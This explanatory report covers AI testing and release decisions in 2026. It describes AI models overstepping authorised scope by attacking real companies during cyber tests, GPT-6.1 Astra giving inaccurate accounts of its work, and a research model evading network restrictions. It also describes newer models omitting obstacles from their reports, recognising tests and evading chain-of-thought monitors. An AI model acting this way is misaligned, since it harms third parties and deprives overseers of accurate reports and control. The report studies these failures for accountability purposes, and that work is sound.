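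Irregular says it timed the post to respect its customers' disclosure processes. A testing firm has good reason not to announce a client's incident without warning. But the timing meant that four developers disclosed what Irregular calls the same issue over about seven weeks, and other companies that use outside testers had to work out the pattern themselves. Irregular could have published the number of clients and affected companies without naming any of them.

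### Whether the models share the blame

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that because one badly configured test environment caused the events, people should read them as a problem with managing a supplier, rather than as four developers losing control of their models and thus as evidence of what models can do. Irregular similarly wrote that its name-collision incident revealed nothing notable about the behaviour of any particular model.

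Anthropic at first took roughly the same view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised this on 9 September after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models were too ready to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and too willing to do harm in order to finish a task. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

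The investigators also restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed their inputs. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were more signs that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that a clearer scope would have helped. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when there was stronger evidence that the network was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

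These reruns also show that one well-behaved run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. A third model, built for internal research, had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it, it usually continued. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three cases is encouraging, but reruns would be needed to show that it stops reliably.

The evidence supports blaming both the environment and the models. None of the models had to defeat a security barrier to get out, and Anthropic believes that a properly isolated network would have prevented all four of its incidents. Once they were out, the models could have limited the damage by using better judgement.

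### New rules for outside testers

By 31 August Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out of the closed environment before the real test, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the exercise can be solved;
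- state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed;
- monitor each run live, alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside the scope.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat other parts of its environment as unreal.

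Anthropic has resumed outside cyber tests under these practices and says it follows them internally too. It didn't explain in its August post how it will check that testers comply or what happens if they don't. Anthropic has tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents. Those that can block actions live reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, where it accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

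OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, when it allows internet access, and what should make a tester stop and report an incident. Irregular promised clearer documents on how each test is set up, more manual review of what models do, and an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also plans a white paper on safe testing. Woodward points out that Irregular's August post gave no dates for these changes and named nobody responsible, so an outsider can't verify them.

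Real attackers use the internet, so closing it off can make tests less realistic. Irregular and the AI Security Institute both argue that some tests need controlled access. The institute's own incident shows how hard that access is to control. In its prompt, the institute named the networks in scope but didn't explain how the models could use the internet.

Anthropic also arranged an outside investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gets access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and can interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The initial agreement covers eight weeks and can be extended. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the January incident, which its first search had missed because it left out some tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had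 Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

Irregular's co-founder, Nevo, says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the firm has lost no customers and that its work with AI developers has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would continue to work with it.

The companies that the models broke into had never agreed to take part. The developers had authorised attacks on fictional companies, and neither they nor Irregular could permit attacks on real ones. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when The Record asked whether the affected companies were considering legal action and whether police had been in touch.

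## From test results to release: MAI-Image and GPT-6.1 Astra

After testing a product, a developer can fix it, limit who gets it, delay it or cancel it. Microsoft has described how it makes these decisions and published a case study of two image generators, both of which it released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model because of its own test results, which is a rarer outcome.

### Microsoft's route to release

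A Microsoft employee who wants to release a generative AI product first answers a few factual questions about it. Microsoft uses the answers to estimate the product's risk and automatically assign requirements. The questions are meant for staff who are not experts in AI risk, and Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure the assessment fits the product. These checks matter because if a developer forgot to mention that an assistant can send email, the product might get the requirements for one that only writes drafts.

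Some requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, while others apply only in certain cases, such as when the product is an agent or a frontier model. For instance, a chatbot that remembers its users between conversations may come under a new policy on sensitive interactions. That policy requires developers to limit how much the chatbot behaves like a person and to help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it.

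The developers assess the risks themselves, and central teams also evaluate the more powerful models and other high-impact products. The AI Red Team attacks a selection of these. Microsoft ranks faults on a severity scale called the AI Security & Safety Bug Bar, which covers security vulnerabilities and harmful content. The scale is aligned with the company's central catalogue of risks so that pre-release testers and incident responders can classify faults in the same way. But Microsoft's account of the release process doesn't link any level on the scale to a decision to hold a product back, so it's unclear whether one severe finding would be enough.

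Some products also need a sensitive-use review, run by the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft requires one if foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that prioritises access to health care might;
- cause serious physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might.

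Copilot Cowork, the office agent described earlier, needed a review because it can act on a user's behalf. Microsoft then released it to early-access customers in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. In May, Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records, to selected American adults, after more than 250 clinicians and members of the public had helped evaluate it. A staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests missed, but it exposes the first users to those faults.

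Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a council that oversees the whole programme, but it meets quarterly, which is not often enough to decide on thousands of releases. In its account of the image generators, Microsoft says that "assessment teams" reviewed the results at every release checkpoint. It doesn't say who could have refused approval or whether the developers could have appealed.

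### Why the totals give no coverage rate

Dividing the AI Red Team's 100 or so operations by Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews does not show that the team tested 4% of what the company released.

| Activity | Period | Total | What Microsoft counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | Variously "features or products", "cases" and "releases" |
| Sensitive-use reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | Cases submitted for review |
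| AI Red Team operations | January to December 2025 | More than 100 | Operations |

The two periods overlap by only six months, so an operation in March 2025, for example, can't be matched with a review in March 2026. Microsoft doesn't split either total by month, so the overlapping months can't be compared separately.

Operations and reviews are also different units. Suppose an assistant has ten new features, each with its own review, and the red team tests the whole assistant in one operation. Dividing operations by reviews gives 10%, although the team tested the entire product. If the team had run ten operations on one feature and none on the others, the same division would give 100%. The 2,500 figure is also ambiguous, because a case might be a new product, a small feature, or a product returning for another review.

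Adding the totals for the two kinds of review wouldn't help, because Cowork, a generative AI product that also had a sensitive-use review, may well be counted in both.

Calculating an exact rate would require a list of everything Microsoft released in one period, showing which products had a red-team operation before release. The list would be more useful if it also gave each product's risk level, because the share of products tested doesn't show whether the most dangerous ones were included.

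The sensitive-use figures show more clearly how the work is changing. The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the latest 12 months. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems built for a particular customer, and about a fifth of those, or fewer than 30 cases, were for health care and life sciences. As with the red team's operations, Microsoft gives these totals without the results, such as how many products the reviewers delayed, changed or rejected.

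### Five tests of MAI-Image-1

Microsoft gives more detail about MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model launched in autumn 2025. The developers decided that the main risks were explicit violence, nudity and harm involving children. They removed such material from the training data, which made the model less likely to learn to depict it. They then tested the model in five steps.

| Step | What the test covered | Result | Response |
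|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model without external filters | A "limited set" of harmful or unsuitable images, especially after jailbreaks | Filters added in the next step |
| 2 | The model with filters on prompts and images | Strong performance, with some difficult cases left | Further refinement |
| 3 | Microsoft's own adversarial prompts | A "small subset" of images that needed a closer look | More detectors |
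| 4 | A public benchmarking platform | More images blocked, and the rest highly ambiguous | None reported |
| 5 | Child safety | Children could appear in pictures when nobody had asked for them | A more sensitive filter |

This order lets the developers separate what the model does from what the filters catch. If they had tested only the finished system, they might not have noticed how much its safety depended on the filters, which another product could configure differently. Cisco tested its reasoning model with and without safeguards for the same purpose, but published the failure rates.

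Microsoft gives no counts for any of the five steps. The "small subset" in step 3 could be five images out of 10,000 or 50 out of 1,000, a hundredfold difference in the rate. Microsoft describes these images as generally mild or ambiguous, which is reassuring, but different reviewers could reach very different counts when the images are ambiguous.

The case study also doesn't clearly identify the testers. It credits steps 2, 3 and 5 to "the team", apparently the model's developers, and names nobody for steps 1 and 4. It doesn't mention the AI Red Team. The public benchmark in step 4 came from outside, but an outsider didn't necessarily run the test or judge the images. Based on this account, the people who built the model probably also did most of the testing.

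The fifth step led to the clearest trade-off. When someone asks for "people jumping on a trampoline", the model may well draw children even though the prompt doesn't mention them. The developers wanted fewer pictures of children in general, and fewer that showed them in worrying situations. They therefore lowered the threshold at which the filter blocks an image, accepting that it would also block more harmless images.

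A filter like this typically gives each image a score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose users request 10,000 images, of which the filter should block 100. At the original threshold, it might catch 90 of those and wrongly block 1% of the 9,900 harmless images, or 99. A stricter threshold might catch 97 and wrongly block 3%, or 297. The change would block seven more unsafe images but also 198 more harmless ones, or about 28 harmless images for each extra unsafe one. Many companies would accept that for child safety but not for, for example, pictures of people drinking wine.

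These numbers are invented, because Microsoft doesn't give its own. The decision seems reasonable given how serious the harm could be. But without Microsoft's figures, outsiders can't judge whether the filter stopped many more unsafe images or mainly blocked harmless requests, such as for a picture of a trampoline.

### Two thousand images from MAI-Image-2

The developers kept the same basic filters for MAI-Image-2, which followed in spring 2026. They also had a new testing platform, built after the first launch because people can't check every possible harm by hand and fixed templates for generating tests go out of date.

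People also reviewed more than 2,000 images that the model had produced during private benchmarking and found what Microsoft calls "a very small number" that might be harmful. Microsoft's example is a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. When the testers investigated further, they found such images only occasionally and could see no pattern. Microsoft concluded that the risk was low and similar to that of the first model. It doesn't say who the reviewers were, whether two people looked at each image, or how often they disagreed.

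A perfect result wouldn't have ruled out rare faults, just as a clean run of Promptfoo's tests doesn't. If the reviewers had found no harmful images among the 2,000, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence, assuming the images were a random sample of what users would request. At that rate, a service that makes a million images a day would produce 1,500 harmful ones daily.

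The images came from benchmarking, so they were probably not a random sample. Microsoft doesn't describe the mix of prompts, and prompts mostly for landscapes and product photographs would be a much easier test than prompts written by people trying to get round the filters.

The same problem affects Microsoft's most important result, that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times testers tried to produce such content, which Microsoft doesn't report.

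Testing continued after the low-risk verdict. Before offering MAI-Image-2 to customers on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the team ran central evaluations and then added more safeguards, including stricter filtering of images of children. The developers of applications such as Bing Image Creator added their own safeguards, including automated judges that inspect each finished picture. In the case study, tests led to changes at several points, but Microsoft reports no result that stopped or postponed the release.

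### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle harder tasks with less help from people. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal safety tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes a similar account to the *New York Times*.

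In the tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project when it should have asked for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Such accounts make the other faults harder to correct, because a user who is told that all went to plan may never find out that the agent overstepped its instructions.

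GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the *Journal* didn't name the evaluations. The press accounts also don't give the scores, the size of the tests or the number of other evaluations. That number matters because two bad results out of three would be alarming, while two out of 50 could be chance, unless those two were the most important or the gap was large.

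Jain described the decision as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. But a more persistent model may also overstep its limits, as some models did when they broke into real companies during Irregular's tests. OpenAI weighed the benefit of persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions and decided not to release the model.

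The "bar" that Jain mentioned might be a fixed score, a rule that a new model must not be worse than the old one, or the judgement of a group of executives who had read the results. The press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI and don't identify who made it. Promptfoo's users can read the pass rate below which their build stops in a configuration file, but the public has only a description in words of the bar for GPT-6.1 Astra.

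Outside tests of the earlier model suggest that the standard allowed some violations of scope. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release. In the institute's simulations, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after the institute had told it that anything not on the list was out of scope. In some runs it concluded that an action was outside the limits but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

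OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway. The institute had tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it identified the test as a possible simulation, so 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers would see. OpenAI also initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. These figures are for GPT-6 Astra, but some news reports put them next to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which could lead readers to think the institute's tests caused that decision.

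A training incident that OpenAI disclosed three days before the *Journal*'s report was also separate. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to work offline got round its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

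### Seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The delay was short, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep it short. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days from going public.

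The new model came with a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. One page is titled "Blocker Deception", which appears to refer to a model hiding obstacles it met during a task.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card as saying that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault, reporting its work badly, but still released GPT-6.2 Astra.

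This may be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or its lapses may have been more dangerous because it also overstepped its authority. Failing to mention an obstacle is also less serious than claiming to have done something that never happened. But the passages thezvi quotes compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI shelved. Comparing all three on the same tests would show what seven more weeks of work achieved and roughly what standard OpenAI required for release.

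OpenAI also reports in the card that both models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, so it adjusted what they refuse. thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly solved.

Two other results affect how much future release tests can prove. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass a release gate and then misbehave in use. thezvi argues that similar scores from one model to the next may hide a decline, because the tests become less trustworthy while the models take on harder work. That is plausible, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm or refute it.

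OpenAI also has formal thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that crosses one needs more protection. GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first model OpenAI had released outside the company that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI still released it, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was different, because it concerned whether the model behaved well enough to be released.

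For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which suggests that a poor result can keep a model from the company's own staff. This makes sense for agents, which can do damage inside the company that builds them. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring all the model's work, including its chain of thought.

### Outside testers in system cards

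To judge whether outside testing made a difference, a reader needs to know who did it, which version they tested, which safeguards were on, and what the developer changed as a result. Developers don't always provide all of this in one place.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. It cites offline tests and a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". "Remediation" indicates that findings led to repairs, but the overview combines the work of employees and outsiders, so it doesn't show which repairs followed from an outsider's finding.

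The AI Security Institute's work is easier to assess because the institute reported its own results. It had access before release, tested without the standard safeguards and compared three models. Its results show what GPT-6 Astra might do if the safeguards failed. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of a protected product would not show this. Eastern Eye doesn't mention any change OpenAI made in response.

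Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is an older example that traces one outside finding from the test to the response. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour Apollo observed to that version's excessive readiness to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt, a fault it had not yet fixed. Before release, it trained later versions to resist such instructions.

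That account is more useful than a list of partner organisations because it includes an unwelcome recommendation and what Anthropic did about it. Apollo's advice concerned an earlier version of the model that customers never received, so it would be unfair to quote it as a verdict on the released model. But if Anthropic had left the advice out because the model had since changed, the public wouldn't have known that an outside tester had objected.

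Both companies decide what goes into their cards. OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 because it released the model. Cards accompany launches, so when a company shelves a model, the tests that mattered most to that decision may get less publicity than the tests of a model that passed. Most of what is known about GPT-6.1 Astra's tests comes from Jain's remarks to a newspaper.

### What stops findings from leading to action

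System cards give the company's view, which the people who do the testing may not share. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, including company red teamers, contractors, engineers, product managers and university researchers. The researchers, from Syracuse University in the United States, found the first participants on social and professional networks, then asked them to suggest others. The online interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room to follow up on the answers.

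The interviewees describe three problems: red teamers in a weak position are marginalised at work, subtle risks to vulnerable users go unnoticed until after release, and the testing often isn't designed around the people who will use the product. Ren and colleagues trace these problems to what they call organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy", a word that usually means rule by the mediocre.

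The second problem is especially hard to address with a release gate, because the decision can be based only on what testers have found. A chatbot may pass every test and still harm a lonely teenager if its effect becomes apparent only after months of conversation. Microsoft's staged releases could catch some of these cases, but only if the early users include the people at risk, and Copilot Health's first users were all adults.

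Ren and colleagues review earlier research on how companies can adopt a safety policy without following it, or follow it so mechanically that the work becomes a formality. Studies of staff who work on AI ethics found that companies set their concerns aside to meet launch deadlines, that managers wanted harms expressed as numbers, and that reorganisations broke up the relationships staff relied on. Raising a concern could also be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which may reduce that risk if employees trust it.

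Ren and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of leading experts on advanced AI at least somewhat agreed that its developers should assess risks before release and bring in outside red teams. The hard part in practice is giving testers enough time, status and information about users, and making someone act on what they find.

The study can't show how common these problems are. The participants had an average age of 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Junior staff can describe being ignored but may not know why an executive overruled them. The published breakdown by employer adds up to 15 people rather than 17, and five of the 15 were university researchers. Only six worked inside technology companies on those companies' own AI risks. These limits don't make their accounts wrong, but testers at Microsoft or OpenAI may not say the same.

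Ren and colleagues recommend research with users and red teaming throughout development rather than just before launch. Testing early helps because it is easier to change a design than to cancel a finished product. A final check is still needed because the model, its filters and its tools can all change in the last weeks before launch.

### What the law requires

Most of the gates described so far are voluntary, and companies can change them. The European Union's AI Act makes some testing compulsory. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then:

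- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing that it documents;
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack.

Adversarial testing here is much the same as red teaming. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, and a developer doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model. A company could therefore do the required tests, find a serious weakness and still release the model, if it could show that it had adequately reduced the risk.

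The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models adds some detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it meets the law. Signatories write down in advance how they will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by the code's safety chapter. They also bring in independent outside evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when a proper search finds nobody qualified. Unlike with a system card, the public may see only a summary of the report to the AI Office, or nothing at all.

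Providers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly documentation. Microsoft treated MAI-Image-1 as a general-purpose model and published a model card and a summary of its training data under the code's transparency chapter. Those documents help customers understand the model, but publishing them doesn't involve the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires for more powerful models. The five steps in Microsoft's case study came from the company's internal standard.

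In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028. Unlike a developer's own report, an audit has someone else check whether the company did what it said it would. The value of that check depends on what the auditor may see. An auditor who reads only the written procedures can confirm that a company has a release gate. To find out whether the gate works, the auditor would also need the original test results, the standard that applied at the time, and the record of who approved the release.
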